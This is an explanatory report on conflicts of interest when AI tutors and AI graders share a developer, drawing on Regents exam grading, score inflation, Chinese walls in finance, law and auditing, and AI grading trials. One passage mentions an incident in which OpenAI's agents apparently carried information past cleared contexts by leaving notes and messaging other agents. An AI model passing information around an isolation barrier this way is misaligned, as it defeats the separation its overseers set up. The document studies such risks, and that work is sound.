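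Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, go further towards a test that has no answers to keep secret. They chose 68 open problems from a public collection of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. All models work without human help on the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none. Because the problems were open, a leaked answer key can't explain those two solutions. A model may still have drawn on partial results in published papers, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their design doesn't control for this.

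This approach makes trust in the evaluator much less important, but it suits few subjects. A computer can check a proof, but a person or an AI judge has to assess the quality of essays, medical advice and tutoring. The problems are also so hard that four of the five systems scored zero, so the test can't rank those four.

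## Evidence from classrooms and examinations

Schools have long let teachers grade their own students. New York State's high-school Regents exams offer a rare way to measure the effect, because the state moved grading out of the students' schools in stages.

### Grading by the student's own school

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million Regents exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. Students needed 65 points out of 100 on each of five core exams to earn the standard diploma, and for some years 55 points earned a lesser one. Teachers at the student's school marked the exams, though not always the student's own teacher. Schools had to re-mark mathematics and science exams that scored between 60 and 64.

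The researchers could see the effect of overly generous marking in the distribution of scores, though they couldn't tell which papers were affected. Normally about as many students should score 64 as 65. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of papers at each score, leaving out scores around the pass marks, and used it to predict how many papers should have had those scores. Far fewer papers than predicted were just below each pass mark, and far more were at or just above it. The shortage and the surplus were about the same size, as they would be if graders had moved papers from the first group to the second. In an article for Stanford University, Andrews (2016) reports that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

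Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers lifted 5.7% of all core papers over a pass mark, and 43.9% of those close enough to a pass mark to be worth lifting.

Honest re-marking is unlikely to explain the surplus, because it would correct errors in both directions and push some papers well past the pass mark. In mathematics and science, where graders could add single points, nearly all the surplus was exactly at 55 and 65. The city's tests for younger students also had important pass marks, but the state graded those centrally, and their scores showed no jump.

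This method detects only manipulation that changes abruptly at a pass mark. If a teacher added two points to every paper, the distribution of scores would stay smooth. It would also stay smooth if an AI grader overrated every essay its own company's tutor had coached, so a smooth distribution is not evidence of fair grading.

### Why teachers raised the scores

Pressure on schools and teachers doesn't seem to explain the manipulation. Teachers lifted 60.0% of papers near the pass marks before federal and city programmes began to judge schools by their results, and 42.4% afterwards. In an experiment that paid staff bonuses partly for exam results, the rate was 41.3% in schools that could earn a bonus and 44.2% in the others. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

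Teachers also used what they knew about their students. Students near the pass mark were less likely to get the extra points if they had behavioural violations or many absences. A rule against financial conflicts of interest would not have covered most of this, because it came from the graders' sympathy and their knowledge of the students.

### What happened when the state ended local grading

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the scores. In May the state banned schools from re-marking papers that scored just below the pass mark. It then ruled that from January 2013 teachers could not grade their own students' exams. New York City tried central grading early. In June 2012 about half of its high schools sent papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them.

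| June exams | Grading rules | Manipulated, pilot schools | Manipulated, other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Local grading, re-marking allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Local grading, no re-marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central grading everywhere | About zero | About zero |

The percentages are shares of the papers close to the 65-point pass mark. Most of the decline came in 2011, while schools were still grading their own students. The ban on re-marking probably explains much of the decline, but the ban came soon after the newspaper report, and teachers who knew reporters were studying the scores may have become more careful.

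The 2012 results isolate the effect of separation better. Manipulation fell by almost 17 percentage points in the pilot schools and by less than one point in the others, so central grading reduced it by about 16 points. The city didn't choose the pilot schools at random, but their earlier exam results were similar to those of the other schools. No school tried central grading while re-marking was still allowed, so the study can't show whether central grading would have been enough by itself.

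The central graders were still New York teachers following the state's scoring guides. Central grading was like clearing an AI judge's context but keeping the same kind of model. It removed the graders' knowledge of the student and their reasons to help, but it would not have removed a preference that most teachers share, such as one for a certain essay structure. A study of bunching at the pass mark could not detect such a preference.

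Inflated scores helped some students and hurt others. Students whose teachers raised their scores over the pass mark were 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate, but 9.8 points less likely to complete the requirements for an advanced diploma. A false pass also made them about 70 percentage points less likely to retake the exam within two years. After the reform, accurate scores served as feedback for many students who failed, and they studied further and later scored well above 65.

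### Inflation without biased graders

Central grading does not stop teachers from tailoring their lessons to a particular test. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that teachers can inflate scores whenever they can predict a test's content, format, style or scoring. For example, if a test covers fractions every year but probability only rarely, a school can drop probability, and its scores will rise faster than its students' knowledge of mathematics, even if every question is good and every grader is honest.

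The usual way to detect this is to compare gains on the test that teachers prepare students for with gains on a test they have no reason to prepare for. Researchers made this comparison in 1991 with third-graders in a large, poor urban school district. Koretz told Rothman (1991), in *Question & Answer*, that two of the comparisons showed gaps of 15 to 16 percentile points, or about eight months of schooling. The gaps were generally larger in mathematics than in reading.

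Kentucky later built a state test around its curriculum standards, partly so that preparing for the test would mean teaching the curriculum. Koretz counts Kentucky among the most serious cases of score inflation in the research literature. Education Week reports that he compared the state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test designed to measure similar skills. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

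*Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* disputes that high stakes cause such gaps. It argues that the evidence is thin and relies heavily on one district and on tests that the researchers did not identify, and that they dismissed deliberate cheating by educators too readily. The criticism of the evidence is fair for the 1991 study. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, which reports the study's early results, explains that the researchers had promised the district confidentiality, which makes their work hard for others to check.

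Evidence from named states is less vulnerable to this objection. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. More recently, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 750 two-year trends in state test scores from 2009 to 2024 with NAEP trends for the same states, grades and subjects. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years.

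That gap is much smaller than the worst ones in 1991. Near the middle of the distribution, 15 percentile points is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which would take 16 years to build up at the recent rate. Few state tests last that long. States changed their tests or pass marks in over a third of the two-year periods, which interrupts the trend and may make the next test harder to predict.

Inflation may not account for the whole 0.05. The state tests and NAEP cover somewhat different material, so students may have improved more at what their state teaches. State and NAEP trends were also strongly correlated (0.74 to 0.83 after correction for measurement error), so state tests still provide a good deal of information about real progress, even though they tend to overstate it.

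*Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) suggests remedies that include redesigning tests to make them harder to game, setting achievable targets and using several measures. None of these requires keeping teachers away from the curriculum. An AI tutor familiar with many years of past exam papers might be very good at finding what a test repeats, so predictable tests could become a larger problem as students use AI tutors more.

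### Rules for people who both teach and examine

ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people's skills, treats offering training and certification within one legal entity as a threat to impartiality, but doesn't ban it. The organisation has to document the threat and show that certification operates independently of training. It must not suggest that buying its course gives a candidate any advantage, or make that course compulsory when an equivalent one exists elsewhere.

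The standard also bars trainers from examining candidates they have taught until two years after the training ends, unless the organisation can show that a shorter gap is safe. Trainers can still examine other people's students during that time. This is similar to New York's final rule, which continued to let teachers grade students other than their own.

England faced a different problem in 2017, when it emerged that teachers at some leading private schools who also helped to write exam papers had passed on information about coming questions. Marking by strangers would not have helped, because the information had leaked before the exam. Ofqual, the exams regulator, decided against banning teachers from writing papers, because exam boards depend on their knowledge of what students of a given age can do. It tightened the safeguards that boards must have. A board can, for example, collect many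 more questions than it needs, so that a teacher who writes one doesn't know whether or when it will appear, although the teacher can still learn what kind of question the board likes.

These rules carry over to AI only in part. The two-year gap relies on an examiner's loyalty to a former student fading. Clearing an AI grader's context immediately removes its information about the student, but waiting does not change preferences in the model's weights. An organisation could follow the rule about individual examiners exactly and still use the same model to coach and certify every candidate.

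### Products that coach and grade

ETS uses e-rater in both its practice service and the real GRE and TOEFL, which is the closest documented link between coaching and certification among AI products. A candidate who has learned to write what e-rater scores highly gains from its share of the real score. Human raters in the real tests limit this advantage but may not remove it.

Turnitin Clarity and Grammarly's AI Grader can both use the assignment's rubric. This matters less as long as an instructor reads the essay and decides the grade.

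A school that buys such a product should ask separately about the model, the rubric and the student's history, because a barrier against sharing one of them does not prevent the others from being shared.

### Whether AI graders favour AI-assisted writing

AI graders that overrated AI-assisted writing would reward students for using AI even when it hadn't improved their work. A trial with adults in Argentina provides some of the best evidence on this, although it was designed to test whether AI narrows the gap between more and less educated workers. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 people to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then graded each answer ten times, using a detailed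 rubric.

Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for people with less education and by 0.83 for people with more. Of those who used it, 64% pasted its full text into their answer. Much of the writing that one OpenAI model graded was therefore produced by another.

The team asked an outside researcher to grade the answers again. He didn't know who had been offered the assistant, and he worked from the scoring plan the team had registered before the trial, without seeing the team's detailed rubric. He tried two versions of rubric-based scoring, and also had a model rank answers in groups of ten and converted the rankings into chess-style ratings. All three methods confirmed that the assistant helped, and that it helped less educated people more.

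This separated the person in charge of the grading from the team that ran the trial, but it didn't separate the grader from the assistant's developer, because the outside researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for his rubric-based scores. His blinding was also incomplete, because it hid who had used the assistant but not the assistant's style.

The team's own comparison across developers is more useful. If GPT-5-mini favoured text by a related model, the assistant's measured benefit should be smaller with graders from other companies. It was somewhat smaller with Google's Gemini Flash 3.0 but somewhat larger with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison therefore gives no consistent sign of favouritism towards text from OpenAI's models, though it can't rule out that all three companies' models overrate AI prose in general.

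Only human graders can test for that. Two economics students marked 117 of the answers without knowing who had used the assistant. The team told them not to be suspicious of very good answers or to mark any answer down for seeming AI-written. Their average scores correlated at 0.95 with GPT-5-mini's.

That correlation is reassuring about the ranking of answers but provides little evidence about favouritism. If an AI grader agreed perfectly with the students except that it added 0.3 standard deviations to every assisted answer, the correlation would still be about 0.99. A better test would compare the assistant's benefit under the human marks with its benefit under the AI marks on the same 117 answers. Because the two sets of marks agree so closely, this comparison could probably detect favouritism of about 0.12 standard deviations.

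Favouritism would hardly affect the trial's main conclusion. The assistant narrowed the education gap from 0.55 to 0.14 standard deviations. Among people who used it, those with less education were 10 percentage points more likely to paste its text in full. If the grader gave each such answer a bonus of 0.3 standard deviations, this would explain only about 0.03 of the narrowing. But the same bonus could noticeably inflate the assistant's estimated benefit for everyone.

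In mathematics, Mao and colleagues found that AI judges grade AI-written solutions more accurately than students' own. Gemini 3 Pro's marks were off by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' solutions, compared with 12.8% of the AI-written ones. Many of its large errors on students' work were too generous, including partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. Changing the surface style of the solutions didn't close the gap in accuracy. A student who hands in AI-written work may therefore get a more predictable mark, but not necessarily a higher one.

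### Performance with and without the assistant

The Argentine trial also shows that an assisted score can be a poor measure of what a person has learned. Immediately after the task, everyone answered a few questions about it without AI. Among less educated people, the assistant had raised task scores by 1.24 standard deviations, but those who had used it scored only 0.17 standard deviations higher on these questions than those who had not. Among more educated people, the difference was 0.07, which could easily be chance.

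The assisted score would badly overstate what a person can do alone, though it isn't inflated if an employer wants to know how well the person works with the assistant. Among people who sought help with an equally large share of the task, those who spent little time did about as well on it as those who spent longer, but much worse on the later questions.

The follow-up also had two kinds of marking. GPT-5-mini graded an open question about the cause of the business problem, and two multiple-choice questions were marked against an answer key. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the open question but no higher on the multiple-choice ones. The AI grader may have rewarded phrasing that people remembered from the assistant. A simpler explanation is that the assistant taught them the cause of the problem but didn't help them read a chart or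 recall a detail, which the multiple-choice questions tested.

### StudentBench

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI tutors without using AI graders, by measuring what students learned in an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. The 2,383 students took a test of 27 mathematical or verbal questions, then worked with an AI or human tutor or watched unrelated videos, and took a second test. Each subject had 13 AI tutors, and students who got one weren't told which model it was.

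Former exam writers for ETS and the test-preparation company Kaplan wrote new questions for the study. The team avoided old GRE questions because they might have been in the AI tutors' training data. Every question had a fixed correct answer, so the score didn't depend on a judge's opinion. The team also swapped the order of the two tests for some students, so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for learning.

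The barrier let both AI and human tutors see which questions the student had got wrong on the first test, and they used these mistakes to plan the lesson. They never saw the second test, and the AI tutors also had instructions not to speculate about its contents.

Students with an AI tutor gained 6.2 percentage points more than students who watched the videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers. They gained 0.6 points less on average than students with a human tutor. The 90% confidence interval for this difference ran from 2.2 points below to 1.0 above, well within the 4.1-point margin the team treated as equivalent. When the subjects were analysed separately, equivalence held for mathematics but not for verbal questions. The interval deserves some caution because students shared tutors, so the comparison had only about 1.6 degrees of freedom.

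StudentBench protects against leaked questions and biased grading, but not against a predictable test. Both tests had the length, timing and question types of the GRE and covered the same concepts. A tutor could raise the second score by teaching students to eliminate wrong answers, which would help on the GRE but hardly at all in a statistics course. The team could find out how much of the gain was broader learning by giving some students a test in another format, as researchers on score inflation have done with NAEP.

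The study also shows why a judge's opinion of teaching can't replace a measurement of learning. In a separate comparison, 51 expert tutors judged pairs of AI-written lesson plans and practice problems, and tended to prefer those by Anthropic's models. But among the strongest quarter of mathematics students, Google's Gemini models produced four of the five highest average gains. The team describes this result as exploratory, and it covers only some of the students, so it doesn't prove that the experts were wrong. Still, a developer who trained a tutor to please expert reviewers would need a test like this one to know whether students had benefited.

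### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have varied whether a human student's AI tutor and AI grader are related. The closest experiments each lack part of that design. StudentBench has human students and AI tutors but no AI grader. The Argentine trial used graders from several companies but an assistant from only one, and that assistant helped with a task instead of teaching a course. An AI system, rather than human students, did all the rewriting in the essay-editing experiment by Pan and colleagues.

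In *Framing, Judging, Steering*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) used simulated students instead of real ones to test a way of grading how well students work with AI. They used one set of models to imitate students and other models to grade them, and repeated the grading with models from two companies. The grades tracked the skills they had given each simulated student. Using separate models is a sensible precaution against a model grading its own output, but simulations can't show how real students respond to a tutor. A student may ignore the advice, misunderstand it or put it into their own words, and any of these could weaken the tutor's influence on the final essay.

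The missing experiment could be relatively small. Researchers could randomly assign students a tutor based on model A or model B, have them write a final essay without help, and have both models grade every essay in a new conversation. If each model scored its own students 0.1 standard deviations too high, A's score minus B's would average 0.2 standard deviations higher for A's students than for B's. Assuming the two models' scores correlate at 0.8, about 310 students, roughly an eighth of the number in StudentBench, would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

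Blind human grades for the same essays would show whether both models overrated tutored students. In a third group, the grader could receive the tutor's conversation with each student, which would separate the effect of shared history from that of a shared model. Some schools already use AI for both tutoring and grading, so they have what this experiment needs.

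## Information barriers in finance, law and auditing

New York protected its Regents exams by sending the papers to teachers at other schools for grading. An investment bank that advises companies and also trades their shares can't hand one of those businesses to another firm, so it puts an information barrier between them. A company that sells both an AI tutor and an AI grader is in much the same position. Finance, law and auditing have decades of experience with such barriers, and researchers have measured how well some of them work.

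### How a bank's wall works

A bank's advisers may learn of a takeover weeks before the public does. If they told the bank's traders, the traders could buy the target's shares before the price rose. Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to write down and enforce procedures against the misuse of material non-public information, meaning unpublished facts that would matter to investors. The law lets firms choose the procedures, as a legal commentary on JD Supra notes. Firms responded by building or strengthening information barriers, known as Chinese walls.

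A joint memo by the New York Stock Exchange and NASD (1991), then the securities dealers' own regulator, sets out minimum standards for information barriers. Departments that regularly receive confidential information work apart from traders and salespeople and keep separate records. The firm also keeps a restricted list and a watch list of securities. It bans or limits its own and its employees' trading in securities on the restricted list. Trading in those on the watch list can usually continue, but compliance staff examine it closely.

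Firms keep two lists partly because a ban can give away a secret. They usually circulate the restricted list to staff, and a trader who sees a new name on it may guess that a deal is coming. Few people see the watch list, so it reveals less, but it helps the firm catch misuse only after the trade.

A question can also reveal a secret. If an adviser asks the bank's oil analyst what a certain refinery is worth, the analyst may work out that someone plans to buy it. In such cases the memo recommends bringing the analyst "over the wall" before asking. The firm promptly tells its compliance or legal department, which then monitors the analyst as a temporary member of the advisory team. The firm also records who crossed, from which department, on what date, for which company and at whose request.

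Lawyers disagreed early on about whether separation was enough by itself. Leonard Chazen thought it was. Lipton and Mazur, in *The Chinese Wall*, replied that ordinary investors expected more, and doubted that courts would accept a wall alone as a defence against a charge of securities fraud. They wanted firms to add restricted lists and a policy of making no recommendations where the firm had a conflict of interest.

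Many firms later had walls that were weaker in practice than on paper. *Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012) summarises what US regulators found when they examined 19 broker-dealers, including six of the largest. People with confidential information had informal, unrecorded conversations with people who sold and traded securities. Some senior executives sat "above the wall", receiving confidential information while they managed trading businesses, and nobody monitored or restricted them. Deal teams sometimes reported transactions late, which delayed monitoring by compliance staff. According to another summary on JD Supra, better practice included checking electronic records to see which employees had opened confidential files.

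### Screening in law firms

Law firms use information barriers to protect clients whom their lawyers represented at earlier firms. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which US states base their own, normally treat a firm as a single lawyer, so one member's conflict disqualifies everyone. Rule 1.10 makes an exception for a conflict that a lawyer brings from an earlier firm. For example, when a lawyer who defended a landlord joins the firm representing the tenant in the same dispute, the new firm can keep the case if it promptly screens the lawyer from it, gives them no share of the fee and notifies the landlord in writing. The landlord can then ask the firm to certify that it is maintaining the screen. Not every state accepts this exception.

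Rule 1.0(k) defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter, through timely procedures that are "reasonably adequate under the circumstances" to protect the information. The exception doesn't cover a conflict that arises inside the firm. If the firm itself had defended the landlord, it couldn't switch sides by giving the case to other partners.

In England, the House of Lords set a stricter standard in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998, reported 1999), after the accountants KPMG tried something similar. Between 1996 and 1998, 168 KPMG staff worked for Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, for about £4.6 million. Most of the fees came from work on a large lawsuit, during which the staff learned what he owned, where it was and which companies he used to hold it. In July 1998 the Brunei Investment Agency, which the prince had once chaired,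 asked KPMG to trace money that had left its funds. Some of that money might have gone to him.

KPMG accepted the work without asking the prince and set up an information barrier. It chose staff who confirmed that they had no confidential information about him. These staff worked mostly in Brunei, or in a restricted room in a separate London building, and used separate file servers. KPMG deleted the electronic records of the earlier work from its own servers, and its solicitors held the paper records. The solicitors also contacted 146 people from the earlier projects, who confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team.

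The judges still stopped KPMG from doing the new work. Lord Millett, who wrote the main opinion, pointed out that people joined both teams from other projects and then returned to them, so it would be very difficult to prevent accidental disclosures. He held that a wall should be "an established part of the organisational structure of the firm", but KPMG had improvised this one and relied on sworn statements by its staff to show that it worked. Once the former client has shown that the firm holds relevant confidences, the firm must prove there is no real risk of a leak. Lord Millett adapted a Canadian test for this, replacing "all reasonable" measures with "effective" ones.

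Another of the judges gave a practical reason for being so strict. After a leak, it may be very difficult to prove how and when the information got out, who received it and what harm it did. The former client can't rely on suing for damages, so the protection has to work from the start.

The ruling alarmed the large accountancy firms. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported that the ruling called for physical separation of departments, including their dining areas, and quoted a lawyer who thought an information barrier within a single department would be very hard to set up.

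A few months later, the High Court's *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999) softened one part of the ruling. The accountants Robson Rhodes were helping investors sue another accounting firm when they announced a merger with it. Mr Justice Laddie rejected the investors' argument that any wall built for the occasion had to fail. He thought an established wall was more likely to work, but that the crucial question was "will the barriers work?" He accepted that a new barrier could be enough if it kept the relevant people physically apart. He also refused to make the investors describe how a harmful leak might happen, because nobody can predict how mistakes will be made.

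### Rules that a computer can enforce

Brewer and Nash's 1989 paper *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* expressed the wall as a set of rules for computer systems. Each file concerns one company, and companies that compete form a conflict class. A user's access depends on what that user has already opened, whereas in military systems it depended on the document's classification and the reader's clearance.

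Write x for a file's conflict class and y for its company. A user may open file r only if, for every file c that the user has already opened,

x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r.

A user can therefore open a file only if each file they opened earlier concerns the same company or belongs to a different conflict class. A new user can open any file, but opening one company's file blocks access to its rivals' files.

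Suppose a consultancy has two rival clients, North Oil and South Oil, and also advises a bank. Ana and Ben work there.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens North Oil's file | Allowed | She has opened nothing yet |
| Ana opens the bank's file | Allowed | The bank is in a different conflict class |
| Ana opens South Oil's file | Refused | She has seen its rival's file |
| Ben opens South Oil's file, then the bank's | Allowed | The two companies don't compete |
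| Ana writes a note in the bank's file | Refused | She could pass North Oil's secrets to Ben |

The last request shows why the first rule isn't enough. Neither Ana nor Ben has opened a forbidden file, but if Ana copied North Oil's drilling plans into the bank's file, Ben could read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a second rule, that a user may write to a company's file only if the first rule allows access and the user can't read confidential information about any other company. They proved that under these rules a company's confidential information never leaves that company's files, even through a chain of people.

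Under the second rule, Ana can't write to the files of either North Oil or the bank, because she can read both. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that the rule left users with very little permission to write, and only in the early stages. He proposed letting the system add new walls as information moves. For example, if Ana wrote to the bank's file, the system could treat the file as also containing North Oil's secrets and close it to Ben.

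Brewer and Nash allow everyone to read sanitised information, which is data disguised so that nobody can tell which company it describes. The disguise works only if the data covers enough companies. If the consultancy published the average profit of North Oil and South Oil, Ana could work out South Oil's profit because she already knew North Oil's.

The rules also set a minimum number of staff. If five competing car makers are clients, the consultancy needs at least five people, because nobody may open the files of more than one of them. It may need more, depending on which other files those people open. For example, if all five have opened North Oil's file, none of them can work for South Oil.

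### Do secrets get through?

Some of the clearest evidence of leaks comes from Germany. In *Know Your Customer*, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber combined regulators' records of individual trades with a register of bank loans to see when a bank traded shares in a company it also lent to. Banks learn a good deal about their borrowers, and the wall should keep this information from their traders.

In the two weeks before important corporate news, the lending banks bought if the news was going to be good and sold if it was going to be bad, then closed these positions soon afterwards. They did this even when the news was unscheduled, so they weren't just preparing for a known results date. The pattern was stronger where the bank was likely to have private information, and expertise in a particular industry or company could not explain the pattern. The study can't show how private information reached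 the traders, but the results are hard to explain unless some of it did.

Seyhun's *Insider Trading and the Effectiveness of Chinese Walls in Securities Firms* (2008) also concluded from trading patterns that information leaked through the walls. But Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) found little evidence that clients of US investment banks profited from what the banks knew about takeovers, share offerings and loans. They suggest that large investors are reluctant to use inside information in ways that someone could trace. If so, records may prevent some leaks because people know that an investigator could read them.

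The law requires every broker-dealer to have procedures against misuse of inside information, so these studies have no comparison group of banks without barriers. They can show that information leaks despite the barriers, but not how much more would leak without them.

### Analysts who knew who the client was

An information barrier does even less to prevent bias that doesn't depend on confidential information. A bank that takes a company public earns a fee and hopes for more business, and its analysts then advise investors on whether to buy the shares. Every analyst knows which bank handled the offering, because the prospectus names it.

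*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared "buy" recommendations for companies that had gone public in 1990 and 1991. Some came from the underwriter, the bank that had sold the shares, and others from banks with no part in the sale. In the three days around a recommendation, the shares beat the market by about 2.7% if the underwriter had issued it and 4.4% if another bank had. Investors evidently suspected some bias but underestimated it, since the underwriters' picks did worse than the others by about 18 percentage points over the following year.

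Recommendations from an underwriter's analysts did worse than those from outsiders, even though the underwriter's analysts should, if anything, have known more about the company, so a lack of information was probably not the problem. Poor skill at choosing shares doesn't explain the result on its own either, since the banks generally did better when they recommended companies that a competitor had taken public.

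The analysts may have been sincere, since a company tends to hire the bank that thinks most highly of it, and the bank's analysts may have shared that opinion. Similarly, an AI judge related to the teacher could overrate the teacher's student because it shares the teacher's preferences, even if it receives no message from the teacher.

US regulators eventually changed the incentives as well as the flow of information. Their 2003 settlement came to cover twelve firms that had published biased research to please banking clients during the dot-com boom. Roland (2025), in *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*, gives its value as $875 million. The firms had to separate research from investment banking and have a chaperone attend communications between the two.

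The current version of these requirements is Rule 2241 of FINRA, the industry regulator that succeeded NASD. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-30* (2015) explains the rule. Under it, investment bankers may not supervise analysts, decide their pay or set the research budget. A committee without bankers must review analysts' pay each year, and nobody may tie that pay to particular banking deals. The firm must forbid retaliation against an analyst whose unfavourable report could lose it business. These provisions change what an analyst gains or loses by being honest.

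The rule also controls information. Bankers may not see a report before publication, even to check facts. The company covered by the report may see some sections of a draft to check facts, but not the summary, the rating or the price target. If the analyst then wants to change the rating, legal or compliance staff must approve a written justification. The firm must keep the drafts for three years. Each report with a rating must also show what share of the firm's ratings are "buy", "hold" and "sell", and how many companies in each group were recent banking clients. Outsiders can use these figures to look for favouritism without seeing confidential files.

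*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) studied analysts' ratings before and after the reforms. Optimistic recommendations became less common and more informative. A bank's analysts were no longer more likely than others to rate its clients optimistically, but they were still reluctant to rate them pessimistically. Recommendations as a whole became less informative, partly because many firms had replaced five rating levels with three.

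This is the best evidence that separating the two roles reduced a bias in judgment, but it can't show which measure worked, because the settlement, the new rules, the publicity and the end of the boom all came within a few years of one another. The remaining reluctance to criticise clients suggests that a bias can persist in a less visible form.

The settlement's special restrictions have now ended. The US Securities and Exchange Commission agreed on 5 December 2025 to end them, partly because Rule 2241 addresses the same conflicts, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). Cook reports in *Time to Move On* that a federal court has since approved this. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the commission, objected in particular to the loss of compulsory chaperones.

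Cook, who defends the rule as FINRA's chief executive, replies that it covers more than 250 firms that the settlement never did. He also points out that analysts at several settlement firms improperly sought business from a company planning to sell shares in 2014, despite the chaperones. The settlement therefore didn't prevent all misconduct, but FINRA's rules also applied to those firms and didn't prevent it either. The case is weak evidence on whether chaperones add protection, and nobody can count the conversations that would have gone wrong without one.

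### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A randomised trial in India provides much stronger evidence on incentives. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had to have their pollution audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client.

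The researchers worked with the state's regulator and 473 factories. About half the factories continued as before. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy in these checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of the factories broke the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much like the surplus of Regents papers just above the pass mark. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, apparently because their owners could no longer rely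 on a favorable report.

Some auditing firms worked in both groups, and they too reported more truthfully under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how the same firms behaved and didn't just bring in more honest ones. The auditors still visited the factories, knew their names and met their managers, so the improvement didn't depend on hiding information.

The trial combined changes to who chose the auditors, who paid them, whether anyone checked their readings and, later, how they were rewarded for accuracy, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment alone might have achieved little without repeat measurements, because a careless auditor would still have had no reason to take accurate readings.

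### Where an AI system is easier to wall off

KPMG's central difficulty was that the 168 people who had worked for Prince Jefri couldn't forget what they had learned. An AI grader has a student's coaching history only if someone supplies it, and if that happens by mistake, the school can delete the conversation and start again. The grader also has no informal contact with the tutor and doesn't return to an old team after a few months.

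The evidence can also be better with an AI grader. In the Bolkiah case, KPMG had to offer sworn statements about what its staff knew and had said. The operator of an AI grader can record every word that enters its context window, so if a student complains, an investigator can look up exactly what the grader received. This would ease the worry in Bolkiah that nobody could reconstruct a leak afterwards.

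The record has to cover every source of information available to the grader, because a grader with a memory feature, a shared folder or web access can receive information that isn't in the teacher's instructions. Clearing a context window achieves little if an agent can leave itself a note elsewhere or exchange messages with other agents, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 incident.

A school could apply Brewer and Nash's two rules by treating the coaching record and the marking of the final essay as rival clients. Under the first rule, an agent that had opened the record could not mark the essay. The second rule would also stop the agent from writing to a student profile that the grader reads, which the first rule alone would allow. A note there such as "strong writer, usually earns an A" would carry the coaching history into the marking.

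Crossing the wall is also easier for an AI model than for a bank's analyst, who keeps the knowledge and may have to stay out of certain work until the deal is public. Suppose a teacher suspects that the tutor wrote some of the sentences in an essay. A separate copy of the model could compare the essay with the coaching record, answer yes or no, and then lose its context. The grader would never see the record. The answer still reveals something about the record, so the school should decide in advance whether the grader or only the teacher receives it.

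### Where the analogy fails

Brewer and Nash start each new user with a blank access record. That is a reasonable simplification for an analyst joining a consultancy, but an AI model has already learned from its training data. If that data included the marking scheme or thousands of the tutor's answers, file permissions set afterwards will not remove what the model learned from them.

Brewer and Nash insisted that a user is a person, not a person running a particular program, because otherwise someone could open North Oil's file with one program and South Oil's with another. An AI product raises the same question of what counts as a user. If each conversation is a separate user, a new conversation starts with a clean record. If the model is the user, its record includes everything in its training, and two conversations with it are like one person using two programs. The first definition suits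 leaks through context, and the second suits leaks through weights.

The reliable way to remove knowledge from a trained model is to retrain it without the material, which is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust the existing weights, but they may only hide what the model knows. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. A barrier for training data therefore has to be in place before training starts, just as Lord Millett wanted a wall in place before the conflict.

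A second difficulty is that copies of a model share every preference. When KPMG staffed its second project with different people, they brought their own habits of judgment. A company that runs its tutor and its grader on copies of one model gets the same habits of judgment in both, however strictly it separates their files. Under the staffing rule, a company that starts a thousand conversations can appear to have a thousand separate graders, though it may have only one or two separately trained models.

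A student's work may still carry the tutor's style after names are removed, just as the student models' answers carried traces of their teachers in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

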